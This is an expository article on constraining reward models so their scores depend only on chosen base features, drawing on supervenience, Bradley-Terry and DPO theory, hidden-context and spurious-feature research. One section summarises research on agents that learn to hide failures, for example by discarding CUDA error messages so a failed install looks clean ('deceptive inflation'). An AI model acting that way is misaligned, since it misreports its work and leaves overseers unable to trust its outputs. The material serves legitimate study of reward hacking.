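# Constraining learned reward models so their outputs vary only with observable features

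## The principle and the models it is applied to

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for a better response. Developers fit it to people's comparisons of pairs of responses, then use its scores to train or steer another AI system, usually a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the scores stand in for human judgement, a fault in them passes into the system. A common fault is that the scores depend on something irrelevant, such as the length of the response, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

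Philosophers use the term supervenience for the requirement that two cases can differ in verdict only if they differ in some underlying feature. A reward model violates this requirement when it gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher score. The observable features on which a reward may depend are its base features, which some papers call causal or core features. A spurious feature is outside the base but still predicts the preference labels in the training data.

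### Supervenience

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare introduced the idea in *The Language of Morals* (1952) with an example about pictures, which Franzén quotes at length in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*. Two pictures by the same artist hang side by side in a gallery, and one is a replica of the other. A visitor can sensibly say that they are exactly alike except that one has a signature. If he says that they are exactly alike except that one is good, his companions will ask what makes it good, and "nothing, that is the only difference" is no answer. Hare allowed that the visitor may be unable to name the further difference, but held that there must be one.

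The principle also applies outside morals. Franzén runs the same test on tasty cocktails and funny stand-up routines, and the result is equally odd each time. The principle can therefore apply to a model that grades answers to questions about cooking or code. The idea was not entirely new in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), G. E. Moore had asserted it thirty years earlier without using the word "supervenience", and Hare recalled hearing the word in Oxford in the 1940s.

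The modern definition comes in two equivalent forms. One set of properties supervenes on another, the base, if a difference in the first requires a difference in the second; or, turned round, if exact similarity in the base guarantees exact similarity in the first. For a reward model, write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $r(x,y)$ for the score and $b(x,y)$ for the list of values that the base features take. The principle is then:

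$$\text{if } b(x,y) = b(x',y'), \text{ then } r(x,y) = r(x',y').$$

This is the same as requiring that the reward be some function of the base features, $r(x,y) = f(b(x,y))$. If there is such an $f$, cases with the same base features get the same score. Conversely, if cases with the same base features always get the same score, we can define $f$ to map each possible list of feature values to the one score that all cases with that list share. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, accordingly describes supervenience as determination, meaning that the base properties fix the others.

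The principle leaves open which function $f$ is. A reward that gives every response a zero satisfies it. So does a sound reward with its sign reversed, which ranks the worst answer first. Supervenience therefore requires only consistency, and a model can satisfy it fully even if it scores responses terribly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* stresses, it also claims only that the two sets of properties vary together, and does not explain why. If every correct answer to some class of questions had the same length, a model could score answers by length and still satisfy the principle with correctness as its base, for as long as the coincidence held. This is why the word "cannot" in the definition matters. The principle covers every response that a system could produce, so agreement on the responses in one dataset is not enough to satisfy it.

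James Klagge, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, restated supervenience as a rule for judges. Anyone who believes two cases are identical in all base respects, but still treats them as ethically different, makes a mistake. This version suits reward models particularly well because it constrains the judge, here the reward model, and doesn't require a view on whether moral facts exist.

### How the scores arise

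The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label recording which of the two an annotator preferred. Such a triple is a preference pair. The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and served at first for ranking players who meet in matches. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the margin, that is, the difference between the two scores:

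$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the margin is 1 and the predicted probability of that preference is about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 0.73. A single score therefore has no meaning as a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that it is not the chance that the response is correct.

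Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences probable. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma$ of the margin, which is about 0.31 in the example and would be about 1.31 if the annotator had chosen the response that scores 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss penalises a model for predicting the labels badly, regardless of which features it uses to predict them.

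*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which annotators' choices follow this formula. The assumptions are that each response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks whichever response comes out higher, and that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Reward modelling also has far less data per item than the model's older use in rankings. In the paper's example, a public leaderboard of 130 chatbots had more than 1.7 million comparisons, whereas in reward modelling each response typically appears in only one, which is too few to estimate a separate score for each response. The reward model instead computes the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that what it learns from one response carries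 over to others. The paper proves that in this set-up the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, provided that the true reward is smooth enough and training comes close to the best possible fit.

### How the scores are used

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so if the top two responses match in every base feature, a violation that separates their scores by only 0.001 determines which one the user sees.

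Reinforcement learning changes the system itself. Researchers call that system the policy, written $\pi(y|x)$, the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training raises the average score of the policy's responses and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the system as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth and colleagues give as

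$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so the size of a score gap matters as well as its direction, and a small $\beta$ magnifies its effect. Lamparth and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 in one experiment. At the exact solution for that value, if two responses match in every base feature but differ in score by 0.1, one response's multiplier is $e^5$, or roughly 148, times the other's. A violation too small to notice in a table of scores can therefore dominate the optimised policy.

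The same formula shows a limit of the principle. If the reward satisfies the principle perfectly, responses to the same prompt with the same base features receive the same factor, so their relative probabilities remain those of the reference policy. If the reference policy favoured long answers among these responses, the trained policy will too.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, one can rearrange the exact solution to recover the reward from the policy:

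$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and $Z(x)$ cancels, since both responses share the prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, and developers can minimise it directly on preference pairs. The policy carries an implicit reward, namely $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its own probability for a response and the reference policy's.

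The principle applies to this implicit reward too. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studies a simple case in which a policy's implicit reward is a weighted sum of core features $c$ and spurious features $s$. The margin between two responses is $\beta(\theta_c^{\top}\Delta c + \theta_s^{\top}\Delta s)$, where the $\Delta$ terms are feature differences and the $\theta$ terms are learned weights. If two responses have the same core features, then $\Delta c = 0$ and their margin is $\beta\theta_s^{\top}\Delta s$. If the spurious features can vary freely while the core ones stay fixed, the principle holds only when every weight in $\theta_s$ is zero.

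### When the principle is empty, and when it fails outright

If the base is the whole text, prompt and response together, any deterministic scorer satisfies the constraint, because two cases with the same base are the same input and so get the same output. Philosophers met this problem long ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that letting the ethical supervene on all properties "purchases plausibility at the price of triviality". Including a unique serial number for each response in the base would also make the constraint trivial, because no two cases would ever have the same base.

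Using an embedding of the text as the observable features hardly helps. The reward models that Sun and colleagues analyse are functions of an embedding by construction, so their scores vary only with it. But an embedding usually carries traces of the text's length and layout as well as its content, and a constraint that lets scores depend on all of these excludes very little.

The principle becomes stricter as the base gets smaller. If factual correctness is the only base feature, two correct answers must score the same even if one is a table and the other a paragraph. Removing features from the base forces more answers to score the same, and if the base is empty, all of them must. Applying the principle therefore requires choosing a base somewhere between an empty one and one that contains every feature, and people disagree about which features to include.

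Some scorers violate the principle even when the base is the whole text. Developers often prompt a language model to act as a judge and grade responses, and language models normally produce their output by random sampling, so the same response may get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. No set of textual features can account for the difference, because the inputs are identical. The trivial version holds again if developers fix the random seed or define the score as the judge's expected grade, but averaging a few runs only shrinks the discrepancy. Human labels have the same problem, since two annotators can disagree about the same pair. A trained reward model turns that disagreement into a single margin, so in this respect it is more consistent than the people it learned from.

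### Nearly alike cases

The exact principle is silent about cases that almost match. That is awkward in practice, because many features come in degrees and any measurement of them has some error, so exact matches may be rare. A graded version fills the gap. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), proposed that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly: the distance between the outcomes of two people should not exceed the distance between the people themselves, on a measure suited to the task. Carried over to rewards, the condition becomes

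$$|r(x,y) - r(x',y')| \le L \cdot d\big(b(x,y),\, b(x',y')\big),$$

where $d$ measures distance between lists of base features and $L$ sets how fast the score may change. When the distance is zero the scores must be equal, which is the exact principle again. The Bradley-Terry formula gives $L$ a readable scale, at least for two responses to one prompt: a permitted gap of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of about 0.525, barely distinguishable from a coin toss.

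Dwork and colleagues stated their condition for outcomes that are probability distributions, so it accommodates a judge whose grades vary from run to run. Such a judge must give nearly the same distribution of grades to nearly alike cases. The graded version requires a measure $d$, which somebody has to supply. It must measure distance between base features rather than between texts, because moving a decimal point in a drug dose alters one character but should sharply lower the reward.

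### What comparisons leave undetermined

If we add an amount $h(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every score from a reward model, the margin between any two responses to the same prompt stays the same, and so do the predicted preferences and the training loss. The shift does not affect best-of-N, which ranks responses within a prompt, and Lamparth and colleagues note that it does not change the optimum under a KL penalty either. Comparisons therefore determine a reward only up to a separate shift for each prompt, no matter how many are collected.

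Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can test the principle only within that prompt, where it requires a margin of zero between responses with the same base features. Suppose that a correct and clear answer to a question about France scores 2, and an answer with the same base features to a question about Peru scores 5. This looks like a violation, but subtracting 3 from every score under the second prompt removes it without changing the margin in any comparison. A trained network does assign a particular level to each prompt, but same-prompt comparisons give no evidence for or against that level.

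A weaker claim still holds across prompts. If the reward has the form $f(b(x,y)) + h(x)$, then $h(x)$ cancels in the margin between two responses to the same prompt. So if the better responses to two prompts have the same $b$, and so do the worse ones, the two margins should be equal, which a tester can check. Comparing raw scores across prompts is less safe because $h(x)$ can differ between them. Lamparth and colleagues measure a reward's reliance on each feature by a regression over prompts and responses together. They point out that a prompt-only shift changes the result, and they supply a variant that such a shift does not affect.

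The restriction comes from the way developers collect data. Sun and colleagues observe that the Bradley-Terry model does not require the two responses to share a prompt, and they argue for comparisons across prompts. An annotator who compared the answer about France with the answer about Peru would provide evidence about the difference between the two shifts. With enough of these comparisons, only one overall constant would remain free, and the principle could be tested in its full form.

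## Choosing the features the reward may depend on

A developer who wants to enforce the principle must first list the base features. Philosophers call the corresponding problem in ethics the base question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as surprisingly hard to answer. The usual answer is "the natural properties", but philosophers define "natural" in very different ways. Frank Jackson suggested the properties that descriptive words such as "round" or "accelerating" refer to. Critics replied that a language may have no words for some of the differences that matter.

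Their reply applies even more strongly to reward models, because a developer's list of features is a very small vocabulary for describing responses. Two responses can match on every listed feature while one is better in a way the list doesn't mention. Lengthening the list helps only up to a point, because a reward that may depend on every feature isn't constrained at all. If the list is too short, the damage appears in the human labels.

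### Labels that depend on something the model never sees

Suppose a company trains an AI assistant for college applicants and asks its customers which responses they prefer. Some responses describe the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Students who need the grant want to hear about it, but most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else. The reward model therefore receives conflicting labels for the same prompt and the same two responses. These labels break the principle relative to the features the model has, since identical cases get different verdicts. The verdicts differ because of the students' incomes, which the training data leave out.

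This example comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which calls such information hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, or a random lapse of attention. The paper writes the value of a response $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ in the data is the share of contexts in which $u(a,z)$ exceeds $u(b,z)$, with ties counting as half.

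Their main theorem describes the result of Bradley-Terry training on such data. It assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a model that can represent any set of scores, and a penalty on large scores. Under these conditions, the trained model ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way.

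A small example shows what this rule ignores. Let 60% of judges gain 1 unit of value from response A over response B, and let the other 40% lose 10 units. Every judge picks the response that is better for them, so A wins 60% of the comparisons. With only these two responses and no penalty on large scores, training fits the margin $m$ at which the predicted probability equals that share:

$$\sigma(m) = 0.6, \qquad m = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

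The average difference in value is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$. The reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B, although B is better by 3.4 on average.

More data would not help. If the 40% lost 1 unit instead of 10, the average would favour A by 0.2 instead of favouring B, but every label would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method that sees only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

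The example assumes that judges always pick the option they prefer. If each judge instead chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, with one unit of value equal to one unit of score, A would win about 44% of the time and the model would favour B by about 0.25. The strength of a preference would then have some influence, because judges make fewer mistakes when their preferences are stronger. This influence soon levels off, because a judge who stands to lose 10 units already picks B almost every time, so raising the loss to 100 has almost no effect.

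Under the Borda rule, the ranking of two responses can also depend on which other responses the developer included in the comparisons. This matters for supervenience because the choice of other responses is not a feature of either response being ranked. In the earlier example with unwavering judges, the developer might add a third response, C, which all the judges rank below B but which the 40% still prefer to A. A then beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 0.7. The trained model now ranks B above A, although no judge has changed their mind about the two. Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of Borda voting. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would rank first again.

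Ignoring the strength of preferences is sometimes reasonable. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average value when hidden context affects every response independently and in the same way, as ordinary random error might. The two rankings differ when hidden context matters much more for some responses than for others, as income does for advice about the grant.

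How the developer should handle a missing feature depends on the feature. A student's income belongs in the base, and the reward can respond to it if the student mentions it in the prompt. If two groups of annotators followed different instructions, the developer can record which instructions applied to each label or train separate reward models. An annotator's mood should stay out of the base, and the disagreement it causes is noise.

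To detect missing features, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that outputs a distribution of possible values for each response instead of a single score. They then compute

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)] + \mathrm{E}[\hat\sigma^2(a)]},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ and $\hat\sigma^2(a)$ are the mean and variance of the distribution for response $a$. A low value means that much of the variation comes from something outside the input. They tried this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. One version of the method gave 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves and 0.53 on the combined data. Another version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Combining the halves lowered the figure both times, so the test does react to a missing feature. But 0.53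 is the mixed-data result in one version and a single-objective result in the other, so a developer can't read a verdict off one number. Nor does the number name the feature that is missing.

Leaving out the annotators' objective caused practical problems. The team tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. The model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

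### Features that matter only sometimes

Length sometimes matters, although it is the usual example of a spurious feature. A four-hundred-word summary fails a prompt that asks for fifty words. When a prompt asks for a full proof, the longer answer is often better because it contains steps that the shorter one skips. Leaving length out of the base seems to prevent the reward from penalising the overlong summary, but including it lets the reward favour long answers on every prompt.

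The designer can resolve this by asking whether a change in length alone, with the other base features fixed, would make the response better or worse. For the proof it would not. Completeness matters and length only correlates with it, so length can stay out once completeness is in the base. For the summary, length does matter, but only relative to the request, so the feature to include is whether the response respects the limit stated in the prompt. The definition of the base allows this feature because $b(x,y)$ depends on the prompt as well as the response. The feature has no effect on prompts that state no limit.

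Replacing length with completeness makes the feature harder to measure. Words can be counted, but a person or another model has to judge completeness, and both make mistakes. Suppose a grader marks two proofs as equally complete. The longer one may still be slightly more complete on average, because the grader missed some of the gaps. An unconstrained reward model can use length to make up for the grader's errors. A constrained model can't, so it may predict human preferences less well even when every feature on its list is the right one. The developer accepts that loss because length stops being a useful clue once a policy learns to pad its answers.

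### What a judge can see and what makes an outcome good

Judges also use length as evidence when they can't check the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs software on a user's computer while the evaluator sees only a log. In one example, the agent must install NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation prints nothing by default, but a "verbose" option prints a long log, which the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator usually takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, training rewards the long log. The paper uses the term overjustification for this behavior, in which the agent makes its output worse to keep the evaluator from underestimating its work.

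The same setting can also produce the opposite error. The agent must install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics chips. It can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves a clean log. An evaluator who rarely suspects this trick prefers the clean log to one with an error, so the agent learns in training to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that, compared with a reference policy, the agent looks better to the evaluator and the evaluator overestimates it more.

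The mathematics connects directly to supervenience. Let $s$ be the full history of what the agent did, $G(s)$ its true value and $O(s)$ what the evaluator sees. The evaluator forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which history $s'$ took place. If each history always produces the same observation, standard training with unlimited comparisons learns, up to a constant,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s').$$

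The right-hand side depends on $s$ only through $O(s)$. The learned reward therefore satisfies the principle exactly, with appearances as its base, so it must give a success and a failure the same score whenever they look alike. The paper proves that this causes predictable harm. A policy that is optimal for $G_{\text{obs}}$ but not for the true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that is not optimal for $G_{\text{obs}}$. The analysis also extends to direct preference optimisation.

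A developer who knows exactly what the evaluator believes on seeing each log can sometimes correct for the evaluator's limited view. In the NumPy example, the comparisons then determine the true value up to a constant. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the two values. A reward can therefore fit the data perfectly while assigning an enormous value to succeeding with the errors suppressed, which would encourage the agent to suppress them.

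Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated evaluator in four versions of these examples. Standard training missed the best policy in all four, and training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The theory predicted leftover ambiguity in the fourth version and also in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. The trial shows that the method can work in toy problems where the beliefs are known exactly, which they never are for real annotators.

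Nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible history of a computer session. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore model a belief as a list of feature strengths, which brings the theory closer to the choice of a base. Each history $\xi$ has true strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, and each observation $o$ has the strengths $\epsilon(o)$ that the evaluator believes are present. The same weights $R$ apply to both:

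$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle, \qquad G_O(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle.$$

For simplicity, the main theory treats the evaluator's feedback as the numbers $G_O(o)$, and an appendix covers choices between pairs. If the developer knows both the true and the believed strengths, the feedback determines the true value whenever every true list of strengths is a weighted sum of believed lists.

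One of their examples concerns an evaluator who reviews code for four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the four code blocks has a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it. Since the evaluator never notices a vulnerability, the weight on that feature doesn't affect the feedback, and a reward that favours vulnerable code fits as well as one that penalises it. Adding a single block with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice determines the weight. The evaluator still misreads the earlier block, but this does no harm because the developer knows about the error. A feature listed in the base therefore also needs training cases in which judges noticed it, because without them the data provide no evidence about how much it should count.

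A smaller base can also make the true value easier to recover. Lang and Forré show this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell which row anything is in. Pressing earns a reward when the hand is on the button, and the developer knows in advance only that no other action can earn one. If the evaluator also doesn't care about orientation, scenes that differ by a rotation or a reflection count as the same. Only three arrangements remain (same square, adjacent squares and diagonal squares), and three observations are enough to determine the value of pressing in each. Without the symmetry assumption, the feedback can't determine these values. A reward could add 1 for pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 in its upside-down mirror image, and the changes would cancel in the feedback because the evaluator can't tell the two apart.

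The symmetry assumption removes orientation from the supervenience base. This works because orientation is irrelevant to this evaluator, but the same assumption would rule out a legitimate difference for someone who reads a page from top to bottom. The result is purely theoretical. To apply the framework, Lang and Forré suggest taking both the true and the believed features from the internal representations of large pretrained models. One way to get the believed features would be to prompt such a model to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this idea speculative and did not test it.

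A more direct remedy is to show the evaluator more. A program normally returns an exit code when it finishes, a number that indicates success or failure, and discarding the error messages doesn't change this number. A developer who shows the exit code to the evaluator and includes it in the base removes much of the CUDA problem without having to model anyone's beliefs. No similar check exists for legal arguments or medical advice. For these, a feature called "correct" means "looks correct to the annotator", and the developer should label it that way.

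### Features that count for and against

Moral particularists doubt the assumption made so far, that a good enough list of features exists. Their doubt starts from cases like one in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000). We learn that an act broke a promise, and judge it wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, exceptions to principles are common and exceptions to exceptions are not unusual.

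Particularists often make two logically independent claims together, which have very different consequences for a reward model. The first is that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, holds this view, according to PhilPapers' *Moral particularism*. The second claim is that no finite set of exceptionless principles specifies which descriptive facts justify which moral verdicts.

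The same feature can make one answer better and another worse without violating supervenience, which requires only that the reward be some function of the base features. For example, precise detail about drug doses makes an answer better when a nurse asks, and worse when the person asking has announced a plan to poison a relative. To capture this, the base must include the stated purpose as well as the detail, and the function must let the two interact. Rewards computed from named features are often weighted sums, which can't do this because they give detail a single weight that raises the score for both people or lowers it for both.

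The claim about principles is a greater threat to the constraint. If it is true, then for any finite list of features a developer writes, two cases may match on every listed feature and still deserve different verdicts, because an unlisted fact overturns the usual verdict in one of them. Supervenience would still hold, since the cases would differ in some unlisted feature. But every workable list would omit something relevant to some cases, and careful judges would break the constraint in those cases for good reasons.

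Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that we learn words like "right" from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, the old examples couldn't guide us in the new cases. They conclude that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it. They can accept that a feature may count for an act in one case and against it in another, since the pattern can be arbitrarily complicated. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2013) examines the related argument that moral words must apply because of how things are, finds it unconvincing, and concludes that this form of particularism is still a viable position.

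A trained reward model follows some pattern, because a network with finitely many parameters computes a definite function of its input. It is unclear whether that function follows the same pattern as good human judgement, and whether anyone can describe the pattern with a manageable list of features. The argument from learning settles neither question. It supports the hope that some base is adequate, but that base may include thousands of features we have no names for, and many different patterns fit any finite set of comparisons. Whether or not the particularists are right, a developer's first list will rarely capture the true pattern. The developer should therefore treat the list as provisional and keep looking for pairs of responses that match on every listed feature but that careful reviewers judge differently.

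### Finding candidate features in preference data

A first list of features can come from the instructions given to annotators and any written statement of how the system should behave. Preference data can suggest further candidates. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) sort features into target features, which developers want the model to learn, and spoiler features, which it learns by accident. They applied this scheme to the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, using GPT-4 Turbo to label every response for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive tone.

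To see which features a reward model rewards, the team regressed its scores on the labels:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs any shift that applies to a whole prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. They compared two open-source reward models, only one of which had trained on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model without this training and 2.09 in the model with it, whose scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 without the training and 0.81 with it, so it was lower but still positive. If eloquence is outside the base, 0.81 estimates how far the model with the training breaks the principle.

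The estimate depends on which features are labelled. The labelling prompt in Revel and colleagues' preprint does not cover length, so if eloquent responses also tend to be long, some of the 0.81 may be a reward for length. The division into targets and spoilers is also too crude for a developer's needs. Honesty is labelled but is not one of the two targets, so it counts as a spoiler, even though the annotators who judged helpfulness were supposed to prefer honest responses too. Choosing features for the base requires deciding what the system ought to value, which a regression on a reward model's scores cannot settle because it shows only what the model has learned to reward.

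We can use the labels to check roughly whether a base is too narrow. GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same marks for helpfulness and harmlessness on 73% of the pairs. If the base contains only these two yes-or-no features, a reward that satisfies the principle must give all those pairs a margin of zero, so it can predict people's preferences on them no better than chance. Even with perfect predictions on the remaining 27%, it would agree with the human labels on only 63.5% of all pairs. The model trained on this dataset agreed with 74%. Its advantage may come from finer degrees of helpfulness, other features that matter, or spurious features, and we can't tell which from these percentages alone. Finer labels would help, but Revel and colleagues mainly used yes-or-no labels because they found during development that the labelling model could not rank responses consistently on a scale from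 1 to 3.

Pairs on which the reward model and the annotators disagree are a good place to look for missing features. These made up 26% of all pairs in Revel and colleagues' data. Among the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's marks favoured one response, they favoured the annotator's choice 86% of the time when both reward models did too, but only 34% of the time when both reward models disagreed with the annotator. Some of the labels in these disagreements are probably mistakes. Others may reflect something the annotator noticed that the feature list omits, and only a person who reads the pair can tell the difference. People can also read the responses for which the distributional method for finding hidden context estimates an unusually wide spread of values.

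Another way to find candidate features is to reword responses and see whether the reward model's preference changes. Revel and colleagues had a second language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, then looked at those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. When rewording made the preferred response sound less positive, the odds that the model switched to the response annotators had rejected rose by a factor of 1.13. The effect is small, but it indicates that the reward model uses tone, so a developer must decide whether to allow that.

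The team chose its spoilers by trial and error and by reading examples, rather than by a systematic search. Some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. Revel and colleagues recommend making a separate list for each dataset, with help from people who know the subject and the culture it comes from.

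## Why ordinary preference training rewards spurious features

Suppose a developer has settled on the base features and found judges who attend only to those. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that a reward model trained on these judges' choices will generally still depend on other features, and that more data of the same kind won't help. Their theorem is correct as stated, but they set aside one case as a coincidence, and the standard model of human judges produces that case.

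### From the loss to the weights

Take again a score that is a weighted sum of base and spurious features, and write $\Delta$ for the preferred response's feature values minus the other's. Moya and colleagues assume that editing a response's spurious features, with its base features held fixed, never changes what people prefer. They work with direct preference optimisation, where the weights $\theta$ measure the change from the reference policy. The loss for one pair is

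$$-\log \sigma(\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Delta).$$

Setting $\beta$ to 1 and the reference weights to zero turns this into the usual reward model loss, so the result applies to both methods.

The model fits best where the average gradient of the loss is zero. For one pair the gradient is $-\beta\,[1-\sigma(\beta\theta^{\top}\Delta)]\,\Delta$. The term in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice, so badly predicted pairs pull hardest. The curved function $\sigma$ generally rules out an exact formula for the solution. Moya and colleagues therefore replace it with a straight line, $\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4}$, which is off by less than 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1. The average gradient becomes

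$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta, \qquad \mu = \mathrm{E}[\Delta], \quad \Sigma = \mathrm{E}[\Delta\Delta^{\top}].$$

The vector $\mu$ records how much more of each feature the preferred responses have on average. The second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ holds the average squares and products of the differences. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\theta^{*} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

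Apart from the factor $2/\beta$, these are the coefficients of a linear regression that predicts which response won, coded as +1 or −1, from the feature differences. With one base feature $b$ and one spurious feature $s$, the spurious weight is

$$\theta_s^{*} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{bb}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{bs}\,\mu_b}{\Sigma_{bb}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{bs}^2}.$$

The two terms in the numerator are the two channels of the theorem. Moya and colleagues call the first mean bias, which is present when preferred responses have more (or less) of the spurious feature on average. They call the second correlation leakage, which is present when the spurious feature varies with the base feature. By the theorem, if $\Sigma$ is invertible and either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{bs}$ is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen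 $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would have no chance of being one.

If better responses tend to be longer and also tend to win, both terms in the numerator are positive, and the minus sign makes them work against each other. Leakage on its own would make the model penalise length. For that to happen, winners would have to be better than losers but not longer on average. Because length and quality go together, something else, such as judges who dislike long answers, would have to be holding the winners' length down.

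### Labels that make the channels cancel

Now suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model in the base features alone. Put the two responses of each pair in random order and let $D$ be the first one's feature values minus the second's. Write $\theta^{\circ}$ for the true weights, which are zero on every spurious feature. The first response wins with probability $\sigma(\theta^{\circ\top}D)$. The difference between winner and loser is $D$ if the first response wins and $-D$ if it loses, so for a given pair its average is

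$$\big(2\sigma(\theta^{\circ\top}D) - 1\big)\,D \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,(\theta^{\circ\top}D)\,D.$$

Averaging over all pairs gives $\mu \approx \tfrac12\,\Sigma\,\theta^{\circ}$, because reversing the sign of a difference leaves its squares and products unchanged. Substituting this into the solution gives

$$\theta^{*} \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\cdot\tfrac12\,\Sigma\,\theta^{\circ} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\theta^{\circ}.$$

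The matrix $\Sigma$ drops out, and with it every correlation between base and spurious features. The spurious weights are zero.

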